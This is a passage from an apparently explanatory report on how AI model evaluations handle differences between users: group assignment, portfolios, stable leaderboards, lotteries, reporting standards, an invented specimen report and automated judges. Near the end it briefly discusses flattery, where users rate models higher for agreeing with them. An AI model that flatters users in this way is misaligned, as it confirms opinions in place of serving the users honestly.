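The gain is 0.19 points, and all of it comes from the Idealists. The other three types keep GPT-4, while a quarter of the users switch to a model that their type rated 0.75 points higher. For any two models, the gain from assignment over the better single model is:

$$\text{gain}=\frac12\left(\sum_k w_k\,|g_k|-|G|\right)$$

If all the rating gaps have the same sign, the two terms are equal and the gain is zero. Assigning models by group therefore helps only if groups differ in which model they rate higher (a crossover interaction).

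The 0.19 is almost certainly too high, because the same ratings were used to choose the models and to score the choice. If the four Idealists who used Claude happened to be lenient raters, Claude would look like the right model for Idealists, and their high ratings would then count as a benefit of assigning it to them. Choosing the higher of two noisy averages for each type can never produce a loss on those same ratings, so noise biases the result upwards.

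If both models were equally good for every type, the formula would still give an average gain of about $0.2\times SE_{\text{gap}}$, where $SE_{\text{gap}}$ is the standard error of one type's gap. With a correlation $r$ of 0.3 between a person's ratings of different tasks, that gain would be 0.11 points, more than half the observed gain. If we use the gaps after partial pooling, which reduced the Idealists' preference for Claude to 0.12 points, the expected gain from assignment is only 0.03 points. If $r$ were zero, this expected gain would be about 0.10 points.

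The usual remedy is to test the assignment on held-out users, whose ratings weren't used to choose it. The researchers would use some participants' ratings to pick a model for each type, then compare how the remaining participants rated the model for their type with how they rated the best single model. If the types don't really differ, the held-out gain will be zero on average. Holding out tasks instead of people wouldn't be enough, because a lenient participant is lenient on all four tasks. If the researchers try several ways of grouping users, they must choose one before looking at the held-out ratings.

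The original experiment is too small to split in half, since each half would have two people of each type per model. But a follow-up would only need to recruit Idealists, because the proposed assignment changes nothing for anyone else. If Idealists really prefer Claude by 0.75 points, about 17 people using each model would give an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. A preference of 0.25 points would require about 150 people per model for the same chance.

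### Assignment by individual taste

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimate how much could be gained by assigning models to users without grouping the users. They fitted a statistical model of voters' tastes to 115,396 English-language votes from Arena, allowing voters to differ in how much they value accuracy, length, tables and other features of an answer. They then predicted how often various assignments would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their sample.

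If a company knew everyone's tastes and gave each user one model for all prompts, 53 per cent of users would get a model other than Gemini, the one that suits the average user. These assignments would win only 55 per cent of comparisons with Gemini, so many people's favourite is evidently not much better for them than the general favourite. Choosing a model for each prompt, regardless of the user, would win 54 per cent.

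Choosing by both user and prompt would give a win rate of 65 per cent, but this requires generating answers from ten models for every prompt and showing the user the best one. If the model has to be chosen before the answers are generated, the advantage nearly disappears. Using 40 of a user's earlier choices gave a win rate of 53 per cent, and adding information about the prompt raised it to 54. This is partly because one model's answers to the same prompt vary a lot in quality. These win rates are all predictions, and Fradkin and colleagues did not test the assignments on real users. I would expect assigning models by Keirsey type to help even less, because a personality type is probably a weaker guide to someone's taste in answers than 40 of their choices.

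A company may not need several models. On 100 prompts, telling Gemini the user's preferences in plain language produced a predicted win rate of 68 per cent against its ordinary answers, slightly better than choosing among ten models' answers. However, 42 per cent of the improvement over a fresh answer came from a single feature, how users value links.

### Portfolios that cover most users

Moondra and colleagues propose choosing a small set of models, called a portfolio, so that nearly every user has at least one good option. Building a portfolio requires setting the largest acceptable error, $\lambda$, and the share of users, $\nu$, who must be "covered", meaning that they have at least one model within that limit.

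In the example with programmers, writers and students, suppose that a model covers a group if the group rates it at least 4. At each step, the greedy algorithm adds the model that covers the most uncovered users. It first adds C, which covers the writers and students, 60 per cent of users. It then adds D, which covers the programmers and completes the portfolio. Choosing the two models with the highest averages, A and B, would leave the programmers uncovered. But if the company sets the threshold at 3.5 instead, it needs only A, which covers everyone.

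The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the smallest portfolio, but the one it finds is guaranteed to be larger by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of users. That logarithm is about 11 for the 89,193 Arena votes that Moondra and colleagues analysed, so the guarantee is rather loose. In practice, the greedy portfolios were within one item of those from a slower optimisation method.

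An Arena vote compares only two models, so it doesn't show which of the others would have satisfied the voter. Moondra and colleagues therefore began with portfolios of rankings, chosen from the nearly 400 they had fitted to separate languages and tasks. At $\lambda=0.35$, a ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a 65 per cent probability of winning. Five rankings together covered 96 per cent of the votes, while the global ranking covered 21 per cent. The researchers conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

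The comparison can't support that conclusion. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it, and nothing determines beforehand which ranking applies to which voter. Take any ranking with wide gaps between the models and add its exact reverse. Whoever wins a vote, one of the two will have predicted it confidently, so this pair covers every vote while containing no information about anybody's preferences. Five rankings in random order, again with wide gaps, would cover on average:

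$$1-0.5^5=97\%$$

Rankings with wide gaps score higher on this measure, and rankings fitted to only a few dozen votes tend to have wide gaps. The greedy portfolio at this threshold consists of the rankings for Thai prompts, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic coding and Romanian domain knowledge. These are unlikely to represent the five main kinds of Arena user. A proper test would use the language and task of each held-out prompt to pick one ranking before seeing the vote, and then count how often the chosen ranking predicted the vote correctly.

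The researchers also chose portfolios of actual AI models, using the same rankings to estimate how likely each model was to satisfy each voter. They report that six models chosen this way cover twice as many votes as the top six on the global leaderboard. But the two sets of figures don't seem to be calculated the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first both on the global leaderboard and in one of the portfolios, yet its coverage by itself is given as 10.6 per cent of votes for the leaderboard and 16.2 per cent for the portfolio.

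These problems come from the vote data rather than from the idea of a portfolio. If a few hundred people each rated every candidate model, a company could count how many of them found at least one model in a portfolio acceptable, then check the result with other people.

### Leaderboards that represent large groups

Haghtalab and colleagues keep the single ranking but change its goal. They assume that users try the top few models and keep the one they like best, so every large group should find a model that suits it near the top. Their criterion is local stability. The top $k$ models are locally stable if, for every other model, at most $1/k$ of users prefer it to all $k$. A ranking is locally stable if this holds for every $k$.

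Assume that everyone in the example votes for the model their group rates higher. A Bradley-Terry fit then ranks the models B, A, C, D, in order of their average win rates. The top two pass the test, because the 40 per cent who prefer D to both A and B are less than half of the users. The top three fail, because the same 40 per cent also prefer D to C, and they are more than a third of the users. Moving D to third place solves this, because only the students, who are 25 per cent of users, prefer C to all of B, A and D.

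Vote totals alone aren't enough to tell whether a leaderboard's top models include every user's favourite. Haghtalab and colleagues demonstrate this with six models and two invented populations. In one population, 60 per cent of users rank the models from *a* (best) to *f* (worst), and 40 per cent rank them in reverse. In the other, every user's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. Both populations produce the same result for every pair of models, so the top three are *a*, *b* and *c* in both. In the first population, these are the three models that 40 per cent of users like least.

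To tell such populations apart, the leaderboard needs many votes from each person. The proposed algorithm fills $k$ places as follows:

1. It divides the places into rounds, with about half of them in the first round and about half of the remainder in each later one.
2. In each round, it finds a random mix of possible sets of models that is close to stable for the users it has not yet served well.
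3. From that mix, it picks the set that leaves the fewest of these users poorly served. It counts someone as well served if their favourite in this set is at least as good as their favourite in a randomly drawn set at least about a quarter of the time.
4. It sets aside the users who are now well served and repeats the process for the rest.

To rank the models, it does this for sets of one, two, four, eight and so on, and lists the new models from each set in turn.

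The proven guarantee is weak because it allows slightly more than $16/k$ of users, instead of $1/k$, to prefer an outside model to the whole set. For a top ten, that limit is over 160 per cent of users, so the guarantee rules out nothing. For a full ranking, the limit is four times larger, so the guarantee rules out nothing for any top group smaller than 64.

The algorithm did much better in a simulation based on Arena. Haghtalab and colleagues took the top 20 models and simulated a group of users for each of 20 categories of prompt, with each group's preferences clustered around that category's ranking of the models. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test at the top four and the top five. The new ranking passed at every cutoff, as did a simpler version that adds one model at a time and has no proven guarantee. Because the groups represent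 categories of prompt, the failures show that different models do best on different tasks, which could happen even if everyone had the same tastes.

The algorithm chooses which pairs to show each user based on their earlier answers, so it had to be tested in a simulation and couldn't be run on votes that Arena had already collected. One run used 39,080 simulated users, who made a median of 24 comparisons and as many as 95. Few visitors would volunteer to make that many, and their answers would also have to be consistent, because the method assumes that each user has one fixed ranking of the models.

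### Lotteries that no model beats

Sometimes majorities go round in circles, and no model beats all the others. In the example, 65 per cent of users prefer A to B, 75 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A. Whichever of these the company picks, a majority would rather have another. (D loses to each of them by 60 to 40.)

A maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory that Khalaf and colleagues apply to AI models, avoids this by giving each model a probability. Let $M_{ij}$ be the majority margin, the share of votes that $i$ wins against $j$ minus the share it loses. The lottery $p$ is maximal if, for every model $j$:

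$$\sum_i p_i\,M_{ij}\ge 0$$

A model drawn from the lottery wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any fixed opponent, if drawing the opponent itself counts as half a win. When three models form a cycle, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here A beats B by 30 points, B beats C by 50 and C beats A by 20, so the lottery gives A 50 per cent, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent. Against B, for example, the lottery's average margin is 0.5 × 0.3 from A plus 0.3 × −0.5 from C, which is zero.

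A standard optimisation program can quickly find maximal lotteries from just the vote totals for each pair of models. These lotteries also have two properties that Bradley-Terry rankings lack. A model that beats every other by majority always gets the full probability, and adding an exact copy of a model only splits that model's probability between the two.

But a maximal lottery doesn't protect minorities. D gets no probability at all, although it is the favourite of 40 per cent of users.

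Khalaf and colleagues introduce the robust lottery, which takes account of groups. It is the lottery with the best result against its toughest opponent under the least favourable mix of users, where a number $\rho$ sets how far the mix may shift from the observed one. At $\rho=0$ it is the ordinary maximal lottery. At $\rho=1$ any mix is possible, even a single group, so it is the lottery with the best result for the worst-served group. In the example, the toughest opponent for each group is that group's favourite model, which the lottery can match only by drawing that model. The best solution is therefore to drop A and give B, C and D a third each.

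Robust lotteries were the mixtures that did better on held-out votes than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone for the worst-served of Arena's four language groups (English, Polish, Russian and Chinese). At $\rho=1$, the mixture combined Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The win rate for the best-served language was slightly lower in exchange. Win rates were also lower on held-out votes than on the votes used for fitting, but raising $\rho$ reduced this drop from about six percentage points to two. Results for ethnic groups in HUMAINE, the panel of American and British raters, followed a similar pattern.

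### What each method protects

The example shows how differently these choices can turn out. The menus assume that everyone finds their favourite, and the lotteries that the company gives each user a model at random:

| Choice | Programmers | Writers | Students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 3.50 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.63 |
| Maximal lottery | 2.95 | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.52 |
| Robust lottery ($\rho=1$) | 3.33 | 3.50 | 3.17 | 3.35 |
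| Portfolio as a menu (C, D) | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 4.53 |
| Top three of the Bradley-Terry ranking as a menu (B, A, C) | 3.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.10 |
| Top three of the stable ranking as a menu (B, A, D) | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.58 |
| Each group's favourite | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.70 |

Choosing the model with the highest average rating guarantees only the highest total satisfaction. Here it also serves minorities well because A is a good compromise, but if the scale went higher and the programmers had rated D high enough, D would have won even though the other groups dislike it.

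Portfolios protect as many users as the company decides to cover. If it sets $\nu$ at 95 per cent, a group of 5 per cent can be left without an acceptable model. Local stability protects large minorities whether or not anyone has identified them, because its definition doesn't refer to groups. But the minority must agree on a particular model, and only a very large minority is protected at the top of the list.

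The robust lottery is meant to help the worst-off group, but it protects that group's win rate, not its ratings. The students average 3.17 if users get models at random, whereas no group averages below 3.50 if everyone gets A. The method uses only votes, which don't show that A is acceptable to every group. A company that has ratings and cares most about the worst-off group could choose the model whose lowest group average is highest, which is again A. The robust lottery is more useful as a shortlist, because every group gets its favourite if users can choose freely among B, C and D.

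### Objections and replies

Many buyers need a single model because they may have to negotiate a contract, check security and train staff for each one. A random draw is also unsuitable for choosing a supplier. For these buyers, the average is still the best starting point, weighted by their own mix of users and perhaps with a minimum rating for every group. They can use the other methods to see what they give up by choosing only one model. In the example, a second model raises the average by 0.90 points and a third by less than 0.2, so a second contract might be worth the extra work, but a third probably isn't.

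Unreliable group results are a more serious problem. A method that looks for the worst-served group will often pick the one with the fewest votes, because small samples produce the most extreme results. For example, the reversal between English and the other languages over Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4 is based on 54 votes in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. Khalaf and colleagues' bound on the lottery's losses doesn't cover this problem, because it allows for uncertainty about each group's size but assumes the group's preferences are known. The improvement on held-out votes is better evidence that the method can handle noise, at least with four large groups. Merging small groups, partial pooling and a lower $\rho$ should all help further.

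These methods are also harder to explain than an average. Few people will understand an algorithm that draws random sets of models, and users may lose trust in a leaderboard they don't understand. But the quantities behind the methods are simple enough to publish without the algorithms. A leaderboard could show what share of users rate at least one of its top three models 4 or higher, or how many prefer a particular lower-ranked model to all three. Calculating either figure requires having the same people judge several models, which few evaluations currently do.

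## What an evaluation should report about differences between users

Readers can calculate an average rating from a table of subgroup results, but they can't recover the subgroup results from the average. A buyer who sees only the average has to assume that its own users resemble the people who rated the models.

Subgroup results are useful even when they show no differences. If the rating gap between models is about the same in every subgroup, with narrow confidence intervals, the average gap applies to any mix of those users, and a company has no reason to assign models by age or personality.

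### What to report

A useful report would contain:

1. How the researchers recruited people and how they weighted the results, with the unweighted result for comparison.
2. The number of people in each subgroup who rated each model. The number of ratings isn't enough, because 400 ratings may come from only 40 people.
3. The full distribution of ratings, meaning how many people in each subgroup gave each model a 1, a 2 and so on.
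4. Each subgroup's rating gap with a 95 per cent interval that treats the person, not the rating, as the observation.
5. An estimate of the interaction, with an interval, and a test for opposite signs if the researchers claim a reversal.
6. Every characteristic the researchers examined, including those that made no difference, and which ones they had planned to examine.
7. Anonymised individual ratings, which Yunusov and colleagues didn't publish.

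### A specimen report

Suppose a company wants to choose between models A and B, and 300 of its customers try both in random order on similar tasks. They rate each model from 1 to 5, then do the same with new tasks two weeks later. The first session produces these invented results:

| Age | People rating both models | Share of customers | Mean of A | Mean of B | Rating gap (95% interval) | Rated A higher / same / B higher |
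|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 120 | 30% | 4.05 | 3.70 | +0.35 (+0.17 to +0.53) | 46% / 35% / 19% |
| 35–54 | 100 | 35% | 3.90 | 3.85 | +0.05 (−0.15 to +0.25) | 32% / 40% / 28% |
| 55 and over | 80 | 35% | 3.60 | 3.95 | −0.35 (−0.57 to −0.13) | 19% / 36% / 45% |
| All, weighted | 300 | 100% | 3.84 | 3.84 | 0.00 (−0.12 to +0.12) | 32% / 37% / 31% |

The full distributions are:

| Age | Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
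|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | A | 2 | 6 | 20 | 48 | 44 |
| 18–34 | B | 4 | 12 | 30 | 44 | 30 |
| 35–54 | A | 2 | 6 | 22 | 40 | 30 |
| 35–54 | B | 2 | 8 | 22 | 39 | 29 |
| 55 and over | A | 3 | 8 | 22 | 32 | 15 |
| 55 and over | B | 1 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 23 |

The rest of the report fits in a third table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Invitations to 2,000 randomly chosen customers, of whom 300 took part |
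| Weighting | By age, to match all customers (unweighted gap: +0.06) |
| Interaction with age | The youngest and oldest groups' gaps differ by 0.70 (0.42 to 0.98); p < 0.001 across all three groups |
| Test for opposite preferences (Gail-Simon) | p = 0.003 |
| Planned characteristics | Age; extraversion (the gap changes by +0.03 per standard deviation, −0.08 to +0.14) |
| Unplanned characteristics | Gender, education, first language, daily use of AI; lowest p-value 0.04, for education |
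| Repeat session | A person's two gaps correlate at 0.35 within age groups |
| Correct answers | A 76%, B 75%; difference +1 point (−5 to +7) |
| Second sample | None yet |
| Data | Individual ratings available, with age group only |

The bottom row of the first table looks like a tie, and its narrow interval shows that this isn't because there were too few people. In the rows above it, the youngest customers prefer A and the oldest prefer B. Both groups' intervals exclude zero, and the test for opposite preferences supports the same conclusion.

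The distributions show that this reversal would hold however the steps of the scale were spaced. Among the youngest users, 77 per cent gave A a 4 or 5, and 62 per cent gave B a 4 or 5. Among the oldest, the figures were 59 per cent for A and 74 per cent for B. Within each group, the same model also leads at every other cut-off.

Another company can recalculate the average using its own mix of users. If 60 per cent of its users are under 35, 30 per cent are middle-aged and 10 per cent are older, A leads by 0.19 points. If those shares are 10, 20 and 70 per cent, B leads by 0.20 points.

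The extraversion result isn't significant, but it is informative because even at the upper end of the interval, people one standard deviation above average would differ from those one standard deviation below by only 0.28 points. The education result is only a lead to follow up, since four unplanned tests have a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck.

Age is an imperfect guide to which model an individual prefers. Given the correlation of 0.35 from the repeat session, and assuming lasting tastes are normally distributed, about 28 per cent of the oldest customers have a lasting preference for A. Giving each age group its preferred model would raise the average rating by 0.12 points. The gain would be about 0.26 points if every customer could find the model that suits their lasting taste, so a menu looks more promising than a default based on age.

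### Designs that make differences measurable

Having each person try both models removes differences between lenient and strict raters, but it introduces order effects. Suppose people rate whichever model they use second 0.2 points higher. The gap (A's rating minus B's) is then 0.2 points too low among those who start with A and 0.2 points too high among those who start with B. These errors cancel if half of each subgroup starts with each model. If 70 per cent of the oldest customers started with A, their gap would be 0.08 points too low, so researchers should balance the order within subgroups as well as overall. They should also randomise which task goes with which model, in case one task is easier.

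Repeating the comparison separates a person's lasting preference $\delta_p$ from the noise $\varepsilon$. Only the lasting part is common to both sessions, so within a subgroup:

$$\operatorname{corr}(g_{p1},g_{p2})=\frac{\operatorname{var}(\delta_p)}{\operatorname{var}(\delta_p)+\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)}$$

A correlation of 0.35 between two sessions means that 35 per cent of the variation between people in one session is lasting. Averaging five sessions would raise this share to 73 per cent, so learning one person's taste takes several sessions. The sessions need to be some days apart and use new tasks. Otherwise people may remember their earlier scores, or a bad mood may affect both sessions, and the correlation will make their tastes look more stable than they are.

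Researchers should measure personality and attitudes before anyone uses a model, because someone who has just struggled with a chatbot may describe themselves as more anxious or less keen on technology.

If a reversal matters to a decision, researchers also need to confirm it in a second sample and write down their prediction beforehand. In the example, they would predict that the youngest customers prefer A and the oldest prefer B, and test nothing else. If the true gap in each group is 0.35, testing 64 people per group would give each prediction an 80 per cent chance of being confirmed, but the chance of confirming both would be only 64 per cent. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 85 people per group. The true gaps may well be smaller than the first estimates, so a careful team would recruit more.

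### What current guidance requires

The guidance closest to this list is *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024), a form for describing experiments in which people judge AI output. Belz and Thomson recommend completing it before the experiment as part of preregistration. The form covers how researchers recruit evaluators, combine ratings, and calculate effect sizes and significance. Where evaluators differ in age, gender or location, researchers should give the number of people in each subgroup, but the form has no field for each subgroup's ratings. Its questions on statistical power concern the number of outputs evaluated, not the number of people. Version 3.0 added two questions about whether evaluators give the same answer when they repeat a judgement, which helps distinguish taste from noise.

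Few researchers report even the makeup of their raters. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing. The model matched an expert-checked sample about as well as individual people did. From 2022 to 2025, papers reported the ages of the people involved for 7.3 per cent of tasks, their gender for 8.3 per cent and their politics for 0.7 per cent. In the four years before, each figure was 1 per cent or lower. Researchers settled disagreements by majority vote in 12 per cent of the later tasks and kept the distribution of answers as the final label in 0.6 per cent.

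Papers gave less detail about evaluating models than about building datasets, although their main claims often rest on those evaluations. A checklist introduced at the conferences in 2022 produced no clear jump in reporting. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting raters' age, gender, nationality and politics for tasks about subjective or socially grounded language. It isn't clear whether rating helpfulness counts as such a task, and the recommendation doesn't cover how raters' answers differed.

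Government guidance mostly addresses other kinds of uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes that evaluators publish confidence intervals, their instructions to human raters and any conflicts of interest. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. That interval accounts for the choice of questions but not for differences between users. The guidance does not require evaluators to describe the raters or break down results by subgroup.

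The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a joint document from nine countries and the European Union, covers automated tests but not how to interpret their results. It advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. To show differences between users, the people making those judgements would also need to be representative, and the check would need to compare more than averages.

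Existing statistical guidance describes methods that could measure differences between users, but applies them to differences between test questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixed models, which estimate several sources of variation at once. In an example from *New Report*, a summary of that work by the US standards agency NIST, a set of AI models averaged about 83 per cent on both a test about simple tables and a test of logical fallacies. Results varied more between questions on the tables test, and more between attempts at the same question on the fallacies test. Evaluators could use the same method to separate differences between users from differences between one user's sessions.

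### Why an automated judge can't replace the missing people

Automated judges, AI models that score other models' answers, cost much less than a panel, but they can miss much of the disagreement between people.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates, chosen from 70 applicants in English and psychology, each read 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, a reasoning model (trained to work through a problem before answering) and a model without that training had written stories from the same premise. The readers didn't know which model wrote which story. They compared the stories on five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, and then chose an overall favourite, with no ties allowed.

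The judge used Llama and Qwen models in five configurations, one for each quality. It scored each story on its own, from 1 to 5, and the story with the higher average counted as its preference. On older stories, its scores had correlated at 0.64 with average human ratings.

| Comparison (20 pairs each) | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Judge's preferences for the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
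| GPT-5, automatic reasoning, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The two columns aren't quite equivalent, because each pair received seven votes from readers but one verdict from the judge, and even a tiny lead in score counted as a win. If 55 per cent of readers had favoured the reasoning model in every pair, a judge that always predicted the majority would have chosen it 100 per cent of the time. But this doesn't explain the DeepSeek result, where most votes went to the other model and the judge agreed with the readers only 30 per cent of the time.

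The readers also differed from each other. One chose the reasoning model in 36.7 per cent of pairs and another in 80 per cent. If every reader had chosen it with the same 55.2 per cent probability, the standard error of each reader's figure would have been about 6.4 percentage points. These two readers were 2.9 standard errors below 55.2 per cent and 3.9 above it. By contrast, all five configurations of the judge strongly favoured the reasoning models.

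A more accurate judge of this kind wouldn't solve the problem, because the researchers chose its configurations for how well they predicted average ratings, and even a perfect prediction of an average doesn't show how people differ. Using several judges doesn't help either, because the differences between AI models aren't a sample of the differences between people. Asking a judge to imitate particular groups could exaggerate the differences between them, as other researchers found with simulated survey respondents.

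Automated scores can also predict the average human score poorly when people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares the two for the answers that divided people most. When the researchers selected these answers by how often pairs of raters disagreed, no correlation exceeded 0.34. The correlations may be low partly because average human scores are less certain when raters disagree.

The story study doesn't establish how much of the readers' disagreement came from lasting differences in taste. Two readers agreed on their overall favourite only 51.9 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. The researchers attribute this to different priorities, because most readers' overall choices matched their choices on particular qualities. However, someone who already has a favourite may also mark it as more engaging and authentic. Showing readers some pairs again a week later would have been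 a better test of whether their preferences last. Seven students are also too few to represent any larger group.

### Objections and replies

Publishing subgroup tables invites false findings, since readers will look for the largest gap and invent a reason for it. Finer divisions also make the estimates less certain. When Jung and colleagues divided Arena's prompts into 100 to 600 clusters, the chance that two models' score distributions overlapped rose almost in proportion to the number of clusters. The remedy is to use a few broad, planned subgroups, report the interaction, apply partial pooling and label everything else as exploratory. Without the tables, companies would still guess which model suits older or more outgoing users, but with less evidence.

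Personality, politics and ethnicity are sensitive, and removing names doesn't always make people anonymous. If the specimen study released each participant's age in three groups, gender in two, education in four and extraversion in five, there would be 120 possible combinations for 300 people. With people spread evenly at random across these, about 25 would be the only person with their combination, and a colleague who knew they took part could look up their ratings. Researchers can release one characteristic at a time, as in the specimen, and share the rest only with people who agree to protect it. European data protection law sets stricter conditions for information such as ethnicity and political opinions, and Belz and Thomson include a question about how researchers handled it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues add that reporting standards shouldn't push anyone to collect sensitive data they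 don't need, and a study of spreadsheet help, for example, probably has no reason to ask about politics.

Subgroup averages can also lead to stereotyping. A product manager who reads that older customers prefer B may give it to all of them, including the 19 per cent who rated A higher. Publishing that percentage next to the average makes this mistake less likely, and the repeat session shows how much worse off those customers would be. Companies can avoid most of the problem by using subgroup results to decide which models to offer, then letting each customer choose.

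Collecting this data costs less than a team might expect. Petrova and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour for a comparison that took about 15 minutes, or £2.25 per person. At that rate, two half-hour sessions with 300 people would cost £2,700, and a half-hour confirmation with 170 new people would cost another £765. Recruitment fees and staff time are extra, and rare groups cost more to find. A small team that can't afford this can still publish the distributions, counts and individual ratings it already has.

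Flattery is harder to deal with, because a subgroup may rate a model highly for agreeing with them, as people did in the debate experiment. Choosing models by subgroup ratings could give everyone an assistant that confirms their opinions. Evaluators can check for this by reporting ratings separately for tasks that involve opinions and tasks that don't. A gap between groups that appears only when people discuss politics probably reflects agreement, while one that also appears in spreadsheet work needs another explanation. Evaluators should also report a measure of success that doesn't depend on the user's opinion. In the specimen, the two models gave correct answers about equally often, so there is no sign that customers overall would lose accuracy by choosing the model they like. But the oldest group had only 80 people, so the study could easily miss a difference of several percentage points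 among them.
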